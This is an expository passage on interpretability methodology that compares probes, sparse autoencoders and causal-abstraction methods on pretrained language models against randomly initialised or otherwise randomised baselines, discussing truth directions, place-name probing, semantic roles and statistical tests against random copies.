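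*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison, using training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. The researchers put several statements, either all true or all false, before a final one, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of context apart. Its ROC-AUC was 0.383 at step 0, 0.587 after 3,000 steps, 0.754 after 20,000 and 0.831 at the end of training. The first score is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests a lot of noise, but the rise over training is much larger than that gap.

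They also offer a reason why predicting text should produce a truth direction. If false statements tend to occur together, a model that recognises one can better predict the next. In an artificial dataset where a share $\rho$ of the texts is true and the rest contain random errors, knowing which kind of text it is reading can save the model up to

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

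bits on the second statement. That is 1 bit if half the texts are true and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer transformer developed a linear truth signal. It first memorised the facts, within about 1,000 training batches, and the signal appeared only after about 7,500. The evidence that real text works this way is thinner. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as chance would predict, but such events made up only 2% of the total.

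A probe can also score perfectly on a pretrained network by detecting something narrower than truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had a ROC-AUC close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, because a matching pair makes the plain statement true and the negated one false.

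In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on plain statements at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance on negated statements for only four of six topics. Around that layer, a direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. An untrained network has no knowledge of cities, so it would presumably have failed on the plain statements, and comparing against it would have made these early-layer probes look like excellent evidence for a truth direction.

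### Why random networks fail on these tasks

For part-of-speech tags, recognising the word gets a probe most of the way. The formula language has seven symbols apart from the equals sign, and recognising them gives the probe almost nothing. Take any formula and swap $T$ with $F$ and $\land$ with $\lor$ throughout. The result always has the opposite value. The formula at the start of this section becomes

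$$(((\neg F) \land T) \land (\neg F)),$$

which is true. Wu and colleagues generated both versions with equal probability, so a formula's length, brackets and negations reveal nothing about its value. The label depends on how the remaining symbols combine with that structure.

A few random units can solve the two-bit exclusive-or. But a formula of 49 symbols contains over 18,000 groups of three symbols, and its value can depend on many more than three. A million labelled pairs were evidently too few for the probe to learn the right combinations from random layers. A pretrained network can compute the value step by step across its layers and represent the result in a form the probe can read.

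The animal statements, by contrast, are difficult mainly because they require knowledge that a random network lacks. "An eagle is a bird" requires very little logic, but the network has no facts about eagles, and labelled statements about other animals don't supply them. In the artificial dataset of Ravfogel and colleagues, the truth signal likewise appeared after the network had memorised the facts, because it arose from comparing the stated fact with the memorised one.

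Random networks should therefore do well on truth datasets where the wording alone predicts the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier could predict truth from words and short letter sequences, without a language model. On most of the eleven datasets it scored between 45% and 56%, close to guessing, but it scored 99% on statements that one number is larger than another and 97% on statements that one is smaller. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on untrained language models also did well at comparing numbers, so the chance scores on animal statements don't generalise to every truth task.

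Testing a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on removes much of this advantage. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, Garg's classifier scored 49%, while published probes on two Llama-2 models scored 97%. Garg didn't test random networks, but the 97% score is better evidence of a general truth direction than a perfect score within one dataset.

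### Perfect scores from the format of a task

As with NLI, even a 50-point lead over a random network can come from a shortcut rather than logical competence. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a shortcut into their data. They gave Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: logic puzzles that call for deduction, science questions that they classed as induction, and problems that ask for the best explanation of two observations (abduction). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

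However, each type came from a single benchmark, so the "deductive" problems were simply the ones from the logic benchmark. The benchmarks also differed in vocabulary and subject, and the abduction problems had two answer options while the others had four. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove from the vectors whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the model's response length. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

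Their paper's title overstates this result. Because the benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same label, removing one also removes the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the network represented types of reasoning. They acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal. They also tried to push the model from one type of reasoning towards another by adding the difference between the average vectors. This worked no better than adding random vectors ($p = 0.286$), but they tried it on at most 15 problems. The safer conclusion is that the 100% score is not evidence about reasoning, because recognising the benchmark is enough to achieve it.

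They did not test an untrained copy of Qwen3-14B, but doing so would not have removed the confound. Pretraining can make science questions easier to recognise by giving related science words similar vectors, and subtracting the untrained copy's score would not remove that gain.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that changing the data can remove the confound. They probed GPT-2-XL and BERT-large for whether an English sentence keeps its meaning when a description replaces a name for the same thing. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos." But "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that they are the same man. The probe scored 100% on both models, but the label depended on the verb, so it could have succeeded by telling "wants" from "speaks".

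Wu and colleagues then put both kinds of verb into every sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording after only one of them. The probe now had to identify which verb the change belonged to. After retraining on these sentences, it scored 50.4% on GPT-2-XL and 51.0% on BERT-large, no better than chance for either pretrained network.

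## Testing a pretrained model against many randomised copies

A random network is one draw from many possible networks, and another draw would give a different score. Most of the random baselines so far come from a few draws at most. That may be enough if the draws score alike, as Wieting and Kiela's random encoders did on SICK entailment. But *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of electrical brain recordings, found a wider spread. Two random draws of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in the worst case one scored 0.857 and the other 0.741. On detecting the brain's response to a stimulus, five of the six pretrained models beat their random versions by 0.032 to 0.065, so the smallest lead was hardly larger than the average difference between two random draws.

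*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the pretrained network with many randomised copies and counting how many do at least as well. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. A probe that succeeds on an untrained network can be similarly misleading.

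### How the test works

The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the pretrained network and on $B$ random copies. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the pretrained network's score and $T^{(b)}$ the score of copy number $b$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the copies that score at least as high as the pretrained network. If 3 of 100 copies do so, the p-value is $4/101$, or about 0.04.

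The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the pretrained network counts as one more draw. If training had made no difference, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it would come first with probability $1/101$, or 0.0099. This is the smallest p-value that 100 copies can give, even if the pretrained network scores far above all of them. The test is valid for any number of copies, and 20 are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

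*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that no false discoveries of this kind can remain if the copies are fully random. That is a little too strong, because about one random network in twenty would still pass at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The risk grows if a researcher tests every layer. BERT-base has 12 layers plus an embedding layer, so that means 13 tests. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0038. A p-value that small requires at least 259 copies, so 100 are too few. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which compares deleting a chosen direction from a network's vectors with deleting random ones, uses 500 random draws for a similar test. Its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, and it corrects for eight main tests with a method that multiplies the smallest p-value by eight. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value after correction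 would have been 0.079.

A solution that takes less compute is to compare the pretrained network's best layer with each copy's best layer. This is a single test, so 100 copies are enough, but it can't show which layers are responsible for the lead.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The first experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 1,000 film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged each review's vectors and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They did the same with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the rest.

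Every pretrained layer scored well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. The pretrained model's lead over the copies tended to grow in the later layers, so the result is also compatible with some benefit from training.

The second experiment was part-of-speech tagging with 500 sentences and one probe per layer. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random copies. Their lead over the random copies was much smaller than their lead over a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

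In the third experiment, the probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The names came from a dataset by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose results had featured in a debate about whether language models contain a "world model". The network was Pythia-160m, and this time the 100 randomised copies kept its trained word embeddings, so only the layers above were random.

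The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. The embeddings alone gave about 0.45. Random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The pretrained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and by the final layers their lead was about 25 standard deviations.

That figure expresses the pretrained model's lead in standard deviations of the copies' scores, so even a small lead can produce a large figure if the copies score nearly alike. The figure makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the lead, but a reader also needs the difference in $R^2$ to judge how much the trained layers add.

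### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result means that too many random copies did as well as the pretrained network to rule out chance, not that training had no effect. Suppose that random copies score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the pretrained network scores 74%. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 9 of 100 copies will reach 74%, and the p-value will be about 0.10, even though the average benefit of training is 4 points.

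Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test texts. An accuracy of around 80% on 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which more texts would reduce. The rest comes from real differences between the copies, since some random weights suit the task better than others. Testing on more texts would not remove these differences, and testing more copies would only give a more precise estimate of their size.

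The spread of the random networks' scores matters so much because the test checks whether a random network could plausibly have achieved the pretrained network's score. To find out whether training helps on average, a researcher needs to compare average scores, preferably over several separately pretrained networks. Training can raise the average slightly even if many random networks score higher than a pretrained one.

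The BERT results are surprising given earlier experiments. On two sentiment datasets, Wieting and Kiela's random encoders lost about 9 points when random word vectors replaced GloVe. If pretrained BERT had a similar lead over its randomised copies, it would go undetected only if the copies' scores had a standard deviation of more than 5 points. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that pretrained BERT beat a fully random copy on part of speech by 14 to 17 points, depending on the dataset. The datasets and probes differ, so these figures don't contradict the test, but they are a good reason not to conclude from 1,000 reviews that pretraining adds nothing to BERT's representation of sentiment.

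Even a precise finding that the pretrained model has no lead over its randomised copies would not mean that a layer lacks the property. The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's outer layers contain no information about part of speech. Much of that information is already linearly available in the word embeddings and survives the random layers. For contrast, the paper suggests a task whose answer a linear probe can't read from the input words. The propositional formulas of Wu and colleagues come close to this, and the random networks scored at chance on them.

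### When random layers make the embeddings worse

In the place-name experiment, a pretrained layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 could have beaten all 100 randomised copies and still scored below the embeddings, which reached 0.45. Its lead over the copies would show only that the trained layers had lost less of the embeddings' extractable information than random ones had.

The same problem affects a much larger set of tests. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, built 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each, the probe has to identify a grammatical feature of one word in a sentence, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday." Each task has 2,000 training examples. The probe has one hidden layer of 50 units, and normally receives a weighted sum of the network's layers, with weights that it learns. These are the average accuracies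 for multilingual BERT and for XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text:

| Representation | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Fully random network | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Most common label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Multilingual BERT scores 23.4 points above the fully random network, 16.9 above the network with trained embeddings and random layers, and 10.4 above its own embeddings alone. Random layers make the trained embeddings harder to use, which accounts for 6.5 of the 16.9 points. For XLM-RoBERTa, the same effect accounts for 7.5 of 17.1 points. The trained layers therefore add about 10 points in both models, much less than the comparison with random layers suggests.

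Acs and colleagues decided against using random networks as baselines, for a different reason. They warn that such a baseline could be misleading, because the probe may only be picking up low-level patterns. Following Zhang and Bowman, they suspected that a probe on a random network relies on the word's identity. When they hid up to two words on either side of the target, or shuffled the sentence, accuracy on random networks changed by less than a point, so the probe was evidently making almost no use of context.

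Their evidence about word identity is convincing, but it seems a better reason to label the baseline correctly than to drop it. A score of 67% on a fully random network is useful because it shows how well a probe can do by memorising words from 2,000 examples. It would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of the grammar in a random network. Random networks can still convey context, as Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM did when the probe had 40,000 sentences to learn from.

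Acs and colleagues also trained a small LSTM from scratch on the same 2,000 examples. It read each sentence letter by letter and beat the pretrained models on only 8 of the 247 tasks. The LSTM is a stronger baseline than a random network in one respect, because it can learn to use context and word endings, while a random network's layers can't adapt. However, its architecture differs from that of the pretrained models, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of training.

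### Larger models on the same places

When the trained layers are far ahead of both the embeddings and the random layers, it matters less which of those two baselines is harder to beat. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) probed two larger models on Gurnee and Tegmark's places. Gurnee and Tegmark's study had started at layer 1, so it couldn't show how much information was available before any processing. The table gives $R^2$ for latitude and longitude on the same test places.

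| Representation | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B, averaged embeddings | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, averaged embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The layers of both models clearly improve on their own embeddings. Barenholtz chose the layer without using the test data, so the lead doesn't come from picking whichever of many layers happened to score best on it. The larger vectors don't explain the lead either, since compressing them to 300 dimensions, the size of GloVe's, lowered the score by at most 0.02.

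It is less clear what the extra $R^2$ represents. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and always outputs the average coordinates of that country's places, scores 0.96 and 0.97. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Most of the model's advantage therefore comes from assigning places to the right country.

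Knowing which place a name refers to also helps. Barenholtz tested vectors that represent individual Wikipedia articles, so two places with the same name can have different vectors. These vectors scored 0.79 on both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B on the same places, although no network had processed the name in context. Llama-2-7B scored higher, at 0.89 and 0.90.

GloVe and the Wikipedia vectors are also trained on text. When a probe does as well on them as on a language model's representations, training may still be essential, but the model's layers needn't have computed anything beyond associations between words. In GloVe, for example, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places are closer to the names of American universities. Comparing the model with a random network can't test this explanation, because the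 random network has learned no such associations.

### Semantic roles and the emergence score

A random network can also be a misleading baseline if some of its parts are trained. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* tests whether pretraining teaches a model to identify who did what to whom. The researchers trained language models of four sizes on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each model then received a question, such as "Who took a walk?", followed by a sentence in which it had to mark the answer. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

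In the main experiment, they froze the transformer layers but trained the word embeddings along with a linear output. They did this because a special token separates the question from the sentence, and the models had never seen it used that way. The control had random layers and the same trainable parts. A fully fine-tuned model, in which all the weights could change, provided the upper reference point. The normalised emergence score is

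$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{random}}},$$

so 0 means that the frozen pretrained layers were no better than random ones, and 1 means that they were as good as full fine-tuning. Model size here is the number of weights in the transformer layers, and the F1 scores are averages over five runs.

| | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
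|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen pretrained layers | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Emergence score | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The frozen layers scored 12 to 19 points higher than the random ones, but the emergence score fell as the models grew because fine-tuned scores improved even faster. This fall doesn't show that larger models learned less about semantic roles in pretraining. If the largest model's fine-tuned score of 65.8 were the upper reference point for all four models, the emergence score would rise with model size, from 0.29 to 0.47.

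Garg proposes a score of the same form that avoids this kind of moving reference point, because its floor and ceiling depend on the data and not on the model under test. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. In one experiment with a small transformer, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. But the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe still recovered about 80% of the range between floor and ceiling. The ceiling is hard to estimate for natural language, however, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

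The trainable embeddings are a bigger problem for the semantic-role result. In a stricter version, the researchers froze all the embeddings except the one for the separating token:

| F1 with fixed embeddings | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Pretrained layers | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Lead | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

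The lead disappeared in the two smaller models and shrank to about 3 or 4 points in the larger ones, where it was still statistically significant ($p = 0.004$ and $p = 0.002$). These p-values come from t-tests on five runs, which assume that the differences are normally distributed. The counting test can't give a p-value below $1/6$ with five copies.

Comparing the two tables shows that most of the pretrained models' original lead came from training the embeddings, which raised their scores by 12 to 13 points but didn't help the random models at all. An embedding alone can't show whether the dog bit the child or the child bit the dog, so the pretrained layers must have done something useful with the adjusted embeddings. This is evidence that pretraining produced layers that are easy to adapt to the task, but much weaker evidence that a linear probe could already read the roles from the frozen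 vectors, which only the stricter version tests.

The researchers attribute the small models' lack of a lead to the difficulty of adapting to the question format through a single token. They also trained linear probes on each layer before any adaptation, which reached F1 scores of 10 to 26. These scores show that the information is available, but without the same probes on random copies, they don't show that pretraining added it.

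### Choosing the control

Each control supports a different conclusion if the pretrained network beats it:

| Control | What a clear lead over it shows |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The vectors carry some information about the property |
| Fully random network | Training made the property easier to extract, in the embeddings or the layers |
| Trained embeddings alone | The layers add something to the separate words |
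| Trained embeddings under random layers | The trained layers do better than untrained mixing |
| An earlier training checkpoint | Later training made the property easier to extract |
| Word vectors from another model | The network offers more than those fixed word associations |

If random layers make the embeddings worse, the pretrained layers should beat both the random layers and the embeddings to support a claim about what the pretrained layers compute. Random layers can also improve the embeddings, as they did for ELMo on most of the edge-probing tasks, and they are then the harder baseline. Researchers can't know in advance which baseline will score higher, so it makes sense to report both.

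The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues is another way to handle damaged embeddings. A researcher could give the probe the word embeddings along with the layers being tested, whether pretrained or random. The random layers would then no longer score lower because they scramble the words, and the pretrained layers' remaining lead would more directly measure what they add in context.

*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares BERT with random vectors of the same size and variance. This control looks strict but tests very little, because the vectors have no connection to the input and a probe can't even identify a word from them. An untrained BERT would probably beat them too.

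Another option that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists is a random rotation of the pretrained vectors. This is useful for claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them all together. But it can't test a linear probe. If $Q$ is the rotation and $w$ the probe's weights, then

$$(Qw)^\top (Qh) = w^\top h,$$

so a probe with rotated weights makes exactly the same predictions from the rotated vectors. Apart from rounding and details of how the probe is trained, every copy ties with the original and the p-value is 1, however much the network has learned.

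Smaller choices in building the random network can also matter. In image recognition, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) reports that how a network's normalisation is handled can decide whether training appears to help it predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

Finally, researchers should compare the two models layer by layer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs in Pythia-70M's vectors that the model has memorised a text. A randomly initialised copy can't have memorised anything, but its effect peaked at 0.327 in the first layer and fell to −0.042 by the sixth and last. The pretrained model's effect peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the sixth. The random copy can therefore explain much of the effect in the early layers but none of it in the last. The average across the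 layers was 0.188 for the random copy and 0.323 for the pretrained model, which suggests that the architecture accounts for almost three fifths of the effect overall but doesn't show how that share changes between layers.

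## Sparse autoencoders and causal methods on random networks

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has labelled, and it can't show whether the network uses them. Two newer methods address these limits. Sparse autoencoders search for meaningful directions without labels. Causal abstraction tests whether altering a network's vectors changes its output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers have tried both on random networks, which often score about as well as trained ones.

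### Turning vectors into described directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is how active that direction is. Nearly all the $z_j$ are zero for any one word. Training makes the sum as close to $h$ as possible while keeping the number of active directions small. Heap and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as $h$ has coordinates, with 32 active at once. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

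A language model labels each direction by generating a short description from the passages in which the direction is most active. The model then uses the description to predict whether the words marked in other passages activated the direction. The description score is the ROC-AUC of these predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three randomised versions of each (step 0 and the two with redrawn weights), and on their control with a new random vector for every occurrence of a word. They calculated description scores for 100 directions per autoencoder. The trained and randomised versions of the largest model scored similarly, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues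 in which description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

Measures of how closely the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors also failed to separate the versions clearly. Another common measure is how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its own vectors. It can't help here, because a random model predicts text badly either way.

The description score is also insensitive to how well an autoencoder reconstructs the vectors. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately crude autoencoder with only twice as many directions as the vectors have coordinates, and four active at once. It reconstructed the vectors much worse than the standard autoencoder did, but its description scores were similar.

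### One word or many

To find a difference that the description score misses, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction spreads over different tokens (words or word pieces). They took the passages in which a direction was most active, added up its activity on each token, and converted the totals into shares $p_t$. The spread is the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

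A direction active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits.

The entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way, so their directions mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. For example, a direction at layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9b responded to the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical equipment and running shoes. Such a direction is easy to describe because naming the word is enough. As with part-of-speech probes, a random network can score well because it preserves word identity.

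The control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Its directions spread over many tokens because no token had a consistent vector, and their descriptions failed. In the randomised models, directions with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had directions that spread over many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the measure misses some learned features. At layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9b, one direction was most active on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority". If it responds to the word mainly after "Economic", it depends on context, but its entropy would still be nearly as low as that of the "trainers" direction. Comparing a direction's activity on the same word in different contexts would detect this dependence.

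### Does a random network preserve structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an autoencoder works on a random network. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, because any passage involves only a few of the many possible concepts, and random layers preserve it. Suppose a word's input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few active concepts and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

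$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so an autoencoder might still recover them. The nonlinear steps in a real network complicate this argument but don't necessarily invalidate it.

The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated vectors from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active in each vector, and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. An autoencoder needed much less activity to reconstruct the structured vectors than the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference almost disappeared, apparently because the network had made even the noise look sparse. The random network also made GloVe word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely.

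They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers. Their noise control doesn't settle this, because it feeds noise into a trained network, not a random one. But sparsity created by the network could at most explain why the reconstructions are good. For a description to be accurate, the direction's activity must also follow something in the text, which in a random network is most likely the word itself.

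### When the autoencoder is random instead

Korznikov and colleagues ask a different question. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model fully trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They built three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions $d_j$ are random and never change, but the autoencoder learns when to activate them.
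- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each direction are random, but the autoencoder learns the directions and the activation thresholds.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

They tested these on one layer of Llama-3-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B. In the probing test, a linear probe receives only the direction most closely associated with a concept, such as a profession or a language. In the editing test, they change some of the $z_j$ for "Paris", for example by copying them from "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The table gives average scores over three runs for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 directions active. Reconstruction is the share of the vectors' variation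 that the autoencoder captures.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On a description test where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, so good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

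Saying that the baselines match the trained autoencoder is generous, because no single baseline does well on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, achieving 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing, but it does poorly on editing. Its editing score is only 0.55, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving others alone. Across all models, layers and baselines, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

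The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows under 10%, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The learned encoder may therefore account for much of the performance.

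Their tests on artificial data provide more direct evidence against reconstruction scores, because the true directions are known. The vectors were sums of about 20 active directions out of 3,200, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%.

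*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports the concern. It found that two of six standard tests could give worse scores as an autoencoder trained, which would make an untrained one look better. For the single-direction probing test, Chanin estimated that two individual runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. That estimate comes from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B where the frozen decoder scored 0.029 below the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes small gaps easier to detect, but the test still has little power to distinguish the frozen decoder from the trained autoencoder.

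The baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* don't measure what pretraining adds to the language model, because they all use a pretrained one. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with a concept that the pretrained vectors already make easy to extract. Separating the effect of having so many directions from the effect of pretraining would also require applying the frozen autoencoders to a randomly initialised language model, which neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues did.

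### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network behaves like a simpler algorithm when a researcher intervenes on it. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A possible algorithm stores one variable, the order in which the names appear. If the order is A, B, B, it answers A, and if the order is A, B, A, it answers B. The researcher replaces the part of the network's vector that supposedly holds this variable with the same part from a text with the other order. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi".

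The variable needn't occupy particular coordinates, so the researcher trains an invertible alignment map $\phi$ that gathers it into a few new ones. The altered vector is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of swapped coordinates, the base is the original sentence and the source is the other one. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to a rotation or something similar, which is a linear map.

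Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under fairly mild further assumptions. The main assumption, which Pimentel and colleagues also made, is that different inputs always get different vectors. The vectors then contain everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer. The remaining layers also produce each answer from a whole region of vectors, so a flexible enough map can send every swapped combination to a vector in the right region, much like a lookup table.

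The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments include them. On the task with the two names, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% with a nonlinear map on randomly initialised Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their scores with this map were lower after full training than at initialisation, so training appeared to make the algorithm harder to find.

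In another experiment, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, meaning the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The most complex map scored over 80% on the randomly initialised version of this network in the best of five runs.

The results with linear maps look much more like an effect of learning. Pythia-410m began to learn the names task at around step 3,000. The linear map's score followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including step 0. Nonlinear maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Training therefore reduced how complex a map had to be to score near 100%.

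### The same problem as an over-powerful probe

Sutter and colleagues compare this with the dispute over probe size. A strong enough map can compute an algorithm's variable by itself, just as a strong enough probe can compute a label. The map has more freedom than a probe in one respect, because it also determines which vector is put back into the network. A perfect score may then reflect a computation in the map, with the network supplying only distinct inputs to the map and a way to produce each answer.

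Restricting the map makes the test partly informative again, but requires assuming something about how networks store information. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, while allowing any nonlinear map makes the result uninformative. Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution to this dilemma, which gives their paper its title. They prefer the linear results but say they can't formally justify that preference. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

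Testing on new words gives another check. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different names, it scored poorly. Its perfect scores had depended on the test names also appearing in training, much as a probe on random vectors depends on words from its training data.

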